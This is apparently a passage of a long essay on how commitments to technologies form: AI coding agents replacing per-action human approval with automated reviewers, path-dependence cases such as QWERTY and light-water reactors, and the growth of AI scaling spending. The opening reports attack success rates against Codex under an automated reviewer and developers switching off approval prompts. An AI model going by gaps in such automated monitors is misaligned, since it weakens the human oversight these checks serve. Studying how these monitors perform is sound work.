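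In late April 2026 OpenAI added a third option, Auto-review, in which a separate agent decides on approval requests that would otherwise go to a person. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate it with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone in manual mode, but Auto-review approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to proceed after four of the refusals and stopped to ask after the other three. Interruptions fell from 720 to 3, in line with OpenAI's general estimate of about 200 times fewer. These figures don't show how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have refused.

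OpenAI gave much the same reason as Anthropic, that frequent prompts drive people to switch off every protection. Trajectory Labs also tested Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Under Auto-review, 5.83 per cent of the attacks succeeded, compared with 19.03 per cent in Full Access. Anthropic paid for and published the comparison, and noted that OpenAI had since released a newer version of Auto-review.

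Cursor, which makes another widely used coding tool, also has an automated reviewer. It blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it examines, and about 7 per cent of chats that use it interrupt the user at least once. Large companies were also losing faith in human approval more generally. The technology news site The Next Web reported in June that Eric Brandwine, a vice-president in Amazon's security division, no longer regarded it as the gold standard, and that Google, Microsoft and IBM agreed.

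### Who chose to end approval of each action

Anthropic's change of default passes the four questions fairly easily. The company had the authority to make the change and announced it on a known date. It had spent months comparing auto mode with manual review. It chose the setting for all new sessions on the affected plans and said it intended to include the rest. The change counts as decided even though the announcement names the people who wrote it but not who approved the change.

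Human approval of each action had begun to disappear before August. Thousands of developers had clicked "don't ask again" or written a rule to get through an afternoon's work. Each had authority over one computer and was usually deciding only about the next step. By June, before any default changed, these individual choices had already made manual approval a formality for many Claude Code users.

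Anthropic built the button and the bypass mode, and in February it published an argument against making people approve every action. In the summer, staff said that almost everyone at the company already used auto mode. So people at Anthropic had certainly considered the principle. But the August tests compared auto mode only with the existing prompts. They didn't include a better kind of human approval, such as a few clear questions about serious actions only, even though users were rejecting 39 per cent of plans and so could evidently engage with some requests. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers mentioned firm limits, visible actions or a way to undo those actions.

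The end of approval for each action in Claude Code was therefore partly a deliberate decision. Anthropic chose what would replace the prompts after its users had mostly stopped reading them, and it never publicly tested the alternative of making the prompts worth reading. Nobody made that decision for the whole industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor each changed their own products, and no body with authority over all of them considered whether a person should still approve an agent's actions.

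A user can return to manual mode with one keystroke, so the new default is hardly a commitment for her. It is closer to a commitment for Nuro, a company that runs research agents overnight in auto mode and has finished work ready for review by morning. If Nuro went back to prompts, it would have to pay someone to stay up and answer them.

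## How a path becomes too costly to leave

Many commitments form the way Nuro's reliance on overnight agents did. People fit their skills, equipment and plans to a practice until they can't change it without changing all of those too. Economists call a process *path-dependent* if its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including minor ones. Such a process can end in lock-in, the extreme form of commitment.

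### A race between two technologies

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur showed how minor events can settle which technology everyone ends up using. According to IIASA, the research institute in Austria that issued the paper, Arthur needed six years and 14 rewrites to get it published because it so challenged economic orthodoxy. It appeared in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

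Arthur imagines two new technologies, A and B, that do the same job. People choose between them one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and never switch. Half are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who naturally prefer B. The two types arrive in an unpredictable order. Both technologies get better with use, because users find faults and makers fix them. A newcomer's payoff therefore depends on her taste and on how many people have already adopted each technology, *n*(A) and *n*(B).

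| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a(R) + r × n(A) | b(R) + r × n(B) |
| S-type | a(S) + s × n(A) | b(S) + s × n(B) |

Here a(R) is larger than b(R), b(S) is larger than a(S), and r and s are the amounts each earlier adopter adds to the payoff for R-types and S-types. An R-type abandons A once n(B) − n(A) is greater than (a(R) − b(R)) / r, because B then has the higher payoff. An S-type abandons B once n(A) − n(B) is greater than (b(S) − a(S)) / s.

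Suppose an R-type values A at 10 + 0.1n(A) and B at 8 + 0.1n(B). She prefers A by 2 when both have the same number of adopters. Each adopter by which B leads reduces that preference by 0.1, so she switches once B leads by more than 20. S-types have the same preferences with A and B swapped. While the gap is smaller than 20, everyone follows their own taste, and the lead is equally likely to move up or down by one with each new adopter, a process called a random walk. Once either technology gets more than 20 ahead, both types choose it and its lead can only grow.

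The average time this takes follows from a short calculation. Let T(d) be the expected number of further adopters before lock-in when A leads by d. The next adopter moves the lead to d + 1 or d − 1 with equal probability, so T(d) = 1 + ½T(d + 1) + ½T(d − 1). If lock-in happens at a lead of 20 either way, the solution is T(d) = 400 − d², which gives 400 adopters from a level start. (At exactly 20, one type is indifferent. If she then stuck to her own taste, lock-in would need a lead of 21 and take 441 adopters on average.)

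After 400 adopters the winner would have 210 users and the loser 190. Judging by market shares, the contest would still look close, but after another 10,000 people had chosen, the winner would have 98 per cent. The early adopters have far more influence than the later ones, whereas Kahn's railway travellers all counted equally. If A happens to get 10 ahead at the start, its chance of winning rises from a half to three-quarters.

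Arthur defines the "small events" behind such a lead as whatever lies outside the observer's knowledge, such as whose machine broke first, so they need not be pure chance. Every adopter may have had a good reason for her choice, even though none of them chose the standard that everyone now has to use.

That standard can also be the worse one. Suppose everyone has the same tastes and A is worth 10 + 0.1n to a new adopter, while B has more room to improve and is worth 8 + 0.3n, where n is the number of people who have already adopted that option. The first adopter picks A because 10 is more than 8, and so does everyone after her. After 100 adoptions, A is worth 20. B would be worth 38 if they had all chosen it instead, but it is untried, so it is worth only 8 to the next person. A government would have to pay her more than 12 to choose B, so a subsidy of 5 would not change her choice.

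Not all technologies behave like this. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because engineers use the best dam sites first, and in such cases Arthur's model predicts a stable mix of technologies. Two technologies can also share a market if both stop improving with use. Arthur also assumed that nobody owned either technology or could set its price. The owner of a trailing product, such as a company with a new AI model, might sell it at a loss to catch up. But according to the 1989 article, lock-in can get worse when people try to predict what others will choose, and a technology may win simply because everyone expects it to.

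### The typewriter keyboard

Arthur mentioned the QWERTY keyboard as an example, and the economic historian Paul David made the example famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Its typebars jammed when struck in quick succession, so he spent six years improving it and moved the keys out of alphabetical order. The arms maker Remington began manufacturing it in 1873. Remington's mechanics moved the R into the top row, which let salesmen quickly type the brand name, TYPE WRITER, using only that row.

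QWERTY had little hold on the market at first. The United States probably had about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s, and rival designers had found ways to avoid jams altogether. One competing layout, the "Ideal", put the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, where a typist's fingers rest. Those ten letters can spell more than 70 per cent of English words.

Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers used Remington's layout from the start. David thought three conditions then fixed QWERTY in place. First, a typewriter was worth little without a typist who knew its layout. Second, the more offices bought QWERTY machines, the more reason typists had to learn QWERTY, which in turn gave offices more reason to buy the machines. Third, retraining a typist was expensive compared with moving the keys on a machine. QWERTY solved a problem that machines without typebars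 didn't have, but between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those machines began to offer it too.

David concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". He relied on the case for a keyboard layout that August Dvorak, an educational psychologist, had patented in the 1930s. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had apparently shown that retraining typists on Dvorak's layout would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

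In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis looked for evidence that QWERTY was inferior and found virtually none. *Typing Errors* (1996), their popular account in *Reason*, describes their search for the Navy study. They asked for it at the Library of Congress, the National Archives and the Navy's own library before they found a copy in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse, the headquarters of a group that promoted Dvorak's layout.

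The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards for 83 hours. Their average speed rose from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75 per cent. Another 18 typists had extra training on QWERTY and gained 28 per cent. But the report didn't explain how the Navy had picked the QWERTY typists. It also compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while comparing the QWERTY group's average on the first four tests with its average on the last four. Just averaging the first four tests cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's top expert on time-and-motion studies and, according to a later researcher, ran the experiment himself.

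A US government test in 1956 found QWERTY at least as efficient as Dvorak. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that research over the next two decades found little or no advantage for Dvorak. Kay (2013) argues in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* that QWERTY and its French and German counterparts were efficient solutions to the needs and technical problems of their own settings.

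After this, the Navy study is worthless as evidence, and David's claim about the "wrong system" has little support left. His account of why the manufacturers converged holds up better, since it doesn't depend on QWERTY being bad. QWERTY is a commitment whether or not it was a mistake, because a typist who would be equally fast on either layout still faces weeks of slow, irritating practice if she switches.

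### Three degrees of path dependence

*Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) separates three claims that people often treat as one. Any of them could apply to a hospital choosing between two patient-record systems.

- *First degree.* The starting point matters, but nobody loses by it. The systems are equally good and the hospital tosses a coin. Ten years later it would be expensive to change, and there is no reason to.
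- *Second degree.* People regret the outcome but could not have known better. The hospital buys the system that looks best, and later finds that it can't exchange data with a new regional network. Replacing it would cost more than it would save.
- *Third degree.* A better path exists, people know about it, and it would repay the cost of taking it, but they stay where they are. Every department would gain if they all moved to another system, but none will move first.

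Liebowitz and Margolis regard only the third degree as a serious challenge to standard economics. They doubt that it is common, because anyone who sees a way to move people to a better option has a financial incentive to do it. For example, a software company could offer the hospital's departments a discount if they all signed up together. QWERTY had been the best-known proposed example of the third degree.

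That is a good answer to the claim that markets usually pick the wrong standard, but it is less reassuring about commitments that nobody examined, because second-degree path dependence can do just as much damage. What people could have known also depends on whether anyone tried to find out. In Arthur's model, nobody pays to develop the neglected technology to see how good it could get, since each adopter does best by choosing whichever technology is better at the time.

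### From submarines to power stations

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which rely on ordinary water to cool the fuel and sustain the reaction. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan attributes their dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted the design early and developed it heavily for submarines.

The Navy needed a reactor that was compact and dependable at sea, and the price of electricity hardly mattered. Under Admiral Hyman Rickover, it put a light-water reactor in its first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, and a sodium-cooled one in its second, *Seawolf*. The sodium system had problems, and the Navy replaced it. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, it turned to Rickover's team, which adapted a reactor it had been designing for an aircraft carrier. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania,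 in 1957. In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete light-water plants at fixed prices and lost money on them, and electricity companies rushed to order them. By then, other designs were years behind in practical experience. France, which had developed its own gas-cooled reactors, switched to light water at the end of the decade.

Simulations of races like this one in Cowan's dissertation, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, suggested that if a technology improves faster with use, the market locks in sooner and is more likely to lock in to the inferior option. Arthur's model helps explain why lock-in comes sooner. If each adopter adds 0.2 instead of 0.1 to the payoff, a lead of 10 is enough to lock in the market, which takes 100 adopters on average instead of 400. People therefore try the alternatives much less before the choice is effectively over.

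The reactor case is stronger than the QWERTY case in that the Navy's role is well documented, and its reasons for choosing light water had nothing to do with the price of household electricity. But the claim that light water is inferior rests on estimates of how other designs would have performed with the same money and practice. Britain persisted with gas-cooled reactors and suffered long delays and large cost overruns, so it is far from obvious that another design would have been better.

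Someone with authority chose light water for submarines and had considered an alternative. The choice of light water for Shippingport was also deliberate, but it concerned one power station that the government wanted soon. Nobody compared the designs as the basis for a worldwide industry, so that larger commitment was at most partly decided.

### When knowledge arrives too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

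One of Collingridge's examples is a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. Their concern was reasonable, since they could see the dust and do something about it. Nobody could have confidently predicted motorway traffic or suburbs that people can't live in without a car, and by the time anyone could, those suburbs had already been built.

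In Arthur's model, the payment needed to persuade an R-type to take B instead of A grows with A's lead. After 50 adopters the typical lead is about 7, and if A has that lead, a payment of just over 2.7 would be enough. When A leads by 1,000, it would take more than 102. But after 50 adopters a government has almost no evidence about which technology will turn out better, so it would be paying to tip the market on a guess.

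The dilemma describes a tendency, with exceptions. Governments removed lead from petrol long after nearly every car in the world ran on it, although that took decades and the last country stopped selling it only in 2021. They phased out ozone-damaging chemicals much faster, partly because manufacturers could develop substitutes that worked in similar equipment. Some harms are visible at the start. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, soon after it went on sale, so ignorance can't fully explain what followed. Collingridge himself put more hope in keeping technologies easy to change than in better forecasts.

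### Throwing good money after bad

People may stay on a path because they chose it, as well as because they would lose something by leaving. The psychologist Barry Staw tested this in an experiment published as *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), which started research on *escalation of commitment*, in which people put more into a failing course of action.

Staw asked 240 business students to play a company's financial vice-president. Half chose one of two divisions to receive $10 million for research and development. The others learned that a different executive had already made the choice. All of them then saw figures for the next five years, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

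Students who had made the first choice themselves and then received bad news gave that division about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave it between $8 million and just over $9 million. Students who had inherited the bad choice saw the same figures and didn't give the division extra, so its poor results alone don't explain the difference. Staw's explanation was that people invest more to justify what they did before.

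Later results are mixed. In 1993 Scott Armstrong, Nicole Coviello and Barbara Safranek published seven comparisons with 365 participants, including three repetitions of an earlier experiment, and found little evidence of the effect. In 2012 Dustin Sleesman and colleagues combined many studies and found that, on average, people responsible for the original decision escalated more. But an average of published studies can exaggerate an effect if researchers don't publish the studies that fail to find it.

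Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Staw and Ha Hoang reported in 1995 that American basketball teams gave more playing time to players they had picked early in the draft, even after allowing for how well those players performed. Teams had used a valuable pick on them and seemed reluctant to waste it. Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber re-examined the question in 1999 with better controls for other explanations, such as a coach's knowledge of a player's potential. They still found escalation, but less of it. The effect is probably real, but it depends on the situation and is smaller than Staw's first experiment suggested.

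Staw's result implies that a manager who takes over a practice nobody chose may find it easier to drop than one she had championed, because she has no decision of her own to defend. But the change is no less difficult in practice. At the clinic whose billing program came to depend on a spreadsheet, a new manager could admit at once that the arrangement was absurd, but she would still have to close the clinic for several days to replace it.

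### Ideas that suit the available chips

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, applied similar reasoning to AI research in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). A research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than competing ideas.

Her main example is the neural network, the kind of program behind today's frontier models. Researchers had worked out the basic method of training one by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow for large networks. Graphics chips, developed for video games, carry out many simple calculations at once, which happens to be what neural networks need. Researchers began to repurpose these chips in the 2000s, and neural networks overtook rival methods of image recognition in 2012.

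An idea can also lose out because it doesn't suit existing chips. Capsule networks, a proposed alternative method for recognising images, depend on operations that run badly on chips built to multiply large grids of numbers. A researcher who tries them may have to wait much longer for each result, and may give up before finding out whether the idea is any good. In 2020 Hooker estimated that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, which is beyond almost anyone who wants to test an idea.

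Chips and research methods reinforce each other much as typewriters and typists did. Chipmakers improve whatever the popular methods use most, and researchers prefer methods that run fast on the chips they can get. Every new data centre full of these chips adds to the popular methods' advantage. Hooker's theory predicts that research will concentrate on methods that suit existing hardware, and that trying anything else will become more expensive.

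The history of neural networks is good evidence that hardware can hold back an excellent idea. It also shows that such an idea can recover, since neural networks eventually succeeded. But it can't show how many better ideas are still held back. To find out, someone would have to build hardware for a neglected method and test it on a large scale, which, according to the theory, hardly anyone will pay for. Hooker's essay relies on examples and doesn't estimate how much progress the hardware lottery has prevented.

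### Delegation that gets worse as it spreads

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's model to people who hand their work to AI and accept the output with little checking. In Arthur's model a technology improves as it spreads. Hila considers what happens if the work gets worse and people carry on anyway. The payoff from delegating, when n people already do so, is

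U(n) = P(n) / C + r × n

P(n) is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, and r is the gain from working in the same way as one more person. Hila assumes that quality falls as n rises, because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to recognise them. (The text allows for quality to improve among the first users and to decline only past some threshold, but the equation comes with the condition that it falls throughout.)

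Each new user changes the payoff by r, minus the fall in quality divided by the effort, C. Suppose quality starts at 10 and drops by 0.05 with each user, C is 1, and r is 0.1. The payoff with n users is then 10 + 0.05n. After 100 users, quality has halved to 5, but the payoff has risen from 10 to 15. If checking everything takes twice the effort, a worker who does it still produces quality of 10, but her payoff is only 5, plus a little from the few people who work as she does. She would gain by joining the others, even though their work is now half as good as hers.

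If r were 0.02, the payoff from delegating would fall by 0.03 with each user, and at about 170 users careful work would have an equal payoff even without any gains from coordination. People would then start checking again. Whether delegation locks in or limits itself therefore depends on how the benefit of doing what everyone else does compares with the rate at which quality declines.

Hila describes the locked-in case as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which everyone would be better off if they all checked, but each person gains by delegating, whatever the others do. Hila doesn't think this outcome is inevitable. A lasting minority of people who care about accuracy or understanding could stop delegation from taking over completely. Colleagues who discuss how they use AI may hold one another to a standard, and employers can require audits or a record of where each claim came from. An employer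 who penalises unchecked work reduces the payoff from delegating in the equation.

In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) expects a related dependence in software engineering. As AI systems write more of the world's software, whoever controls the models and tools gains more influence over what others can build, and the ability to develop and check software becomes a matter of national independence.

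Hila's paper is pure theory and estimates none of the quantities in its equation. The Claude Code figures show how quickly people delegated and how rarely they refused a prompt. These figures measure adoption, but a practice can spread widely without becoming costly to leave. To measure r, a researcher would need to know how much worse off one person is when she checks her work and her colleagues don't. Measuring the cost of leaving would require taking the AI away and seeing how people manage.

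A medical study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) came close to that last test. It compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. If the doctors had lost some of their skill, centres that gave up the AI would now find fewer adenomas than they did before adopting it, though nobody would have decided to accept that loss. But the study didn't assign patients at random, and other changes at the centres, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, could account for some or all of the fall.

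## Scaling: from research bet to long-term contracts

Graphics chips let neural networks overtake rival methods in 2012, and they also gave AI companies a simple way to keep improving the networks by using more chips. *Scaling* means making a model more capable by increasing its parameters, its training data and the computing power used to train it, known as *compute*. In July 2017 OpenAI had 600 graphics chips. By October 2026 Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to data centres, leases and energy, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026).

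### What the 2020 formula promised

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out how much a language model gains from extra compute. They trained models with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured the *loss* of each, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen. If a developer divides the compute well between model size and data, the loss is roughly

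L(C) = (310,000,000 / C)^0.050

where C is the compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit of about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ calculations. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.891, so it cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. The next 11 per cent costs ten times as much again. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, which is about a million.

Kaplan and colleagues found that the pattern held across a hundred-million-fold range of compute with no sign of levelling off, though they noted that it eventually must. A more recent account of the theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), adds a floor below which the loss cannot fall, and treats the formula as a description of particular experiments rather than a universal law.

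Developers liked the formula because it let them estimate a model's loss before paying to train it, even if the model was many times larger than any they had built. But the formula doesn't show whether an 11 per cent fall in loss is worth ten times the money, or predict which new abilities will come with it. Someone has to judge whether the increase is worthwhile each time, and a company can keep approving one increase after another without ever asking where it means to stop.

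### OpenAI's emails, 2016 to 2018

OpenAI's leaders bet on compute well before they had a formula. Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who left in 2018 and accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. A jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, and Musk said he would appeal. Each side published the emails that suited it, but their documents are consistent on the need for compute.

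In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, told Musk that AI lacked key ideas. Large clusters of chips were worth having, he wrote, but "they play a less important role". But by June 2017 he attributed 95 per cent of progress to running big experiments quickly, and he wanted ten times as many graphics chips within two months.

One step in between was OpenAI's work on the computer game Dota 2. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, testified in 2026 that OpenAI's first Dota program trained on 16 processor cores and that the team then doubled the number every week. According to Lawler and Lopatto (2026), he said they kept expecting the improvement to peter out, "but it never did". He also said the program became twice as good with each doubling, but this is not a measurement, and he was a defendant recalling events from nine years earlier. But Sutskever had reported at the time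 that adding compute was still improving performance.

In an email on 12 July 2017 (published in OpenAI, 2024), Sutskever asked for an increase from 600 chips to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million plus running expenses. After that, OpenAI would have to "exponentially increase" its hardware spending every year. He thought OpenAI could eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, with less than $10 billion of hardware. Brockman and Sam Altman had originally planned to raise $100 million for the whole organisation.

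The founders spent most of the next two years arguing about how to pay for this. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* records a long list of options:

- *Donations.* Brockman and Sutskever believed they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman was confident only of tens of millions.
- *A merger with Cerebras*, a start-up that was designing AI chips.
- *A for-profit company.* Talks broke down in September 2017 because Sutskever and Brockman feared that Musk would end up with absolute control.
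- *A sale of digital currency.* OpenAI's safety staff worried about unintended effects, and Musk refused to support it.
- *Joining Tesla*, Musk's car company, which he preferred.
- *A government project.* Brockman listed this as a later stage, with question marks in place of a date.

Every item on the list is a way of paying for compute. The founders hardly discussed doing without it. Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, came closest in January 2018, when he warned Musk that an organisation without the money to compete with Google might only be helping Google by publishing its research. But he also suspected that compute was necessary for AGI and "possibly even sufficient", so he proposed finding a richer parent organisation.

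In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could make up to 100 times their money, anything beyond that belonged to the original nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept control. A draft of the announcement said OpenAI would have to raise many billions of dollars, and that it had needed to grow faster than planned "due to the exponential growth of compute investments in the field". This wording makes the growth sound like an outside pressure, but Sutskever had been proposing since 2017 that OpenAI add to it.

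### Microsoft's changes of mind

OpenAI's first arrangement with Microsoft was easy to leave. In September 2016 Microsoft offered $60 million of computing for $10 million over three years, and wanted OpenAI to promote its products in return. Musk said the terms made him nauseous. He wanted no contract at all, so that either side could walk away, while Altman said his team wanted more certainty of getting the capacity. They settled on about $50 million of computing, with no promotion and either side free to end the deal at any time.

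A year later Altman asked for much more, probably about $300 million at Microsoft's list prices. Jason Zander, then head of Microsoft's cloud business, replied that the deal would have to bring in more than $500 million of extra revenue to make sense, according to Windows Central. Microsoft turned the request down, and OpenAI took the Dota work to Google. In early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was still complaining that OpenAI treated the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (graphics chips).

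Scott had changed his mind by June 2019. In an email to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates, he wrote that he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*). Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 court documents and found that Gates had wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead. Nadella and Scott prevailed, and in July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, with an option to invest a second billion, and got exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing.

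Microsoft's decision therefore had a date, two people with authority and a serious alternative, but the company committed itself one step at a time. It agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023. In court in May 2026, Nadella called the investment a "one-way door". Microsoft couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams had to manage with less computing power. Nadella has every reason to remember a successful bet as bold, but he evidently understood Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI before he increased it. GeekWire also reported an email from April 2022, before the largest investment, in which he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. (IBM had let Microsoft supply the software for its personal computers, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable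 business.)

Microsoft's money also changed OpenAI's purpose. According to the 2019 draft, the company hoped to work out how to make money only after it had created safe AGI, though it was open to revenue that didn't distract it, such as from licensing. By 2022, the goal that people inside OpenAI cited most was $100 million in revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice-president. Altman had told employees that Microsoft wanted to see this before it invested again. Someone at OpenAI chose that target to keep the compute coming, but the need for compute had turned a research laboratory into a company that needed customers.

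### GPT-3 and the rivals

OpenAI's language models grew quickly over the same period. GPT-2, from February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. Musk had left by then and there are fewer published emails, so they don't show who approved GPT-3 or what else OpenAI might have done with the compute. GPT-3's design fits the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. By their formula, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on less than twice as much data.

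Competitors soon followed. Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and others who had worked on the scaling paper left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021. The same year, Google's DeepMind trained a model with 280 billion parameters. After ChatGPT succeeded, Google merged its two main AI labs, and Musk started xAI.

Almost everyone involved could cite a competitor as a reason for their decisions. OpenAI's founders were afraid of Google in 2017, and so were Microsoft's executives in 2019. By 2023 Google had good reason to be afraid of both. These fears were probably sincere, and mostly accurate. But when a company responded to a rival's spending, it gave that rival another reason to spend.

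### Which obligations a company can cancel

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counted more than $210 billion of capital spending (spending on lasting assets such as buildings and servers) by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta between July and September 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The four companies planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in all of 2026, up from the about $640 billion they had planned in January.

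Besides this year's spending, companies have signed contracts for future years, which investors can easily miss. When a company leases an unfinished data centre, the lease appears only in a footnote to its accounts until the landlord hands over the building, when the rent is counted as a liability. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026), an explainer from the newsletter Second Order by TKN, puts the total of such leases at about $1.3 trillion for the five companies in Bloomberg's count. Bloomberg's $3 trillion also includes leases, so the two figures overlap.

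| Obligation | Size in autumn 2026 | What it takes to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Spending plans for 2026 | $720–740 billion (four companies) | The company can change its plans, but it had already spent over $515 billion by the end of September |
| Leases that have not started | About $1.3 trillion (five companies) | The tenant usually owes the rent once the building is ready, unless it finds another tenant or pays the landlord to release it |
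| Orders for servers and power | Part of the $3 trillion | Depends on the contract: a buyer may be able to cancel an undelivered server for a fee, but many power contracts require payment even for unused electricity |
| Alphabet's guarantees of other firms' rent | $48.0 billion | Alphabet pays only if the tenant defaults, but it can't choose when that happens |

Debt is the least flexible commitment, because a borrower owes the money regardless of demand for AI. The headline totals don't separate commitments a company could cancel cheaply from those it couldn't. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) points out that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon each count their orders differently, which also makes the totals hard to compare.

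Alphabet's guarantees link these contracts. When a smaller company wants to rent a data centre, the landlord needs a loan to build it, and the lender doubts that the tenant will last. Alphabet therefore promises to take over the space and pay the rent if the tenant can't. The amount it guarantees has nearly tripled, from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025 to $48 billion, with another $27.7 billion promised (Sean, 2026, *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*). Tenants would be most likely to default if demand for AI fell, and Alphabet would then have to take over data centres when it had the least use for them.

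OpenAI and Microsoft depend on each other in a similar way. In 2016 either company could easily have ended their arrangement. Since then, OpenAI has promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft has come to own about 27 per cent of OpenAI. If OpenAI cut back, Microsoft would lose a customer and part of the value of its stake, while still owing rent on many of its data centres.

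### What the fall in AI shares showed

Investors became nervous about these obligations in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November. According to 24/7 Wall St., an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about how companies would finance the spending and whether it would pay, and wondered whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres.

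When a company's share price falls, it still owes the payments on its leases, but raising the money becomes harder. In October Meta was selling $35 billion of new shares, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack*. If a company's share price falls by a fifth, the company has to sell a quarter more shares to raise the same amount, which leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the business. Lenders may also ask for higher interest.

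The fall is weak evidence that the contracts are a mistake, because share prices reflect many worries at once and often recover. Demand was also strong, and Amazon's cloud business said it had sold all its capacity into 2028. But the fall does show that investors had begun to treat signed contracts as a risk as well as a sign of growth. Investors can make further expansion more expensive, but they have much less power over contracts the companies have already signed.

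### Who chose the pace

The answers to the four questions support reading each company's growth as a strategy that a few people chose and openly described. Sutskever put the plan in writing in 2017, OpenAI said publicly in 2019 that it would need billions of dollars, and Nadella overruled Gates. The answers also support the view that no company, government or electorate ever chose how fast the industry as a whole would grow.

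OpenAI's bet counts as decided, because the creation of the capped-profit company is an identifiable moment and the people who created it had authority. They compared many ways of funding the scaling, although the only real alternative to scaling was Sutskever's earlier belief that ideas mattered more, which he had considered and dropped. They also considered the whole course, at least up to $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI's $250 billion promise to Microsoft is 25 times that amount. The comparison is rough, because the $250 billion also pays for serving customers, but nothing in the early emails suggests that the founders were choosing anything on that scale.

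Microsoft partly decided to rely on OpenAI in 2019, when Nadella chose to invest a first billion dollars in it instead of pursuing an in-house project. By January 2023 he had seen that Microsoft was coming to depend on OpenAI and committed to that course anyway, so it seems fair to call the reliance a decision from then on.

For the industry, the answer to all four questions is no. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing four to five times a year. Nobody picked that rate. Governments could have tried, and some American legislators now want the power to limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but no public body had set a pace for the industry when the companies signed these contracts.

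Kahn's railway travellers were numerous, but only a handful of companies account for most of the spending on AI, and they watch one another closely. They might be able to agree on a slower pace, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, so they would probably need a government's permission.

The lack of an industry-wide decision therefore does little to excuse any one company's commitments. Microsoft refused to fund OpenAI's expansion in 2017 because the deal didn't make financial sense, and it survived. Two years later its executives chose to invest because they judged, perhaps correctly, that refusing again was the greater risk.

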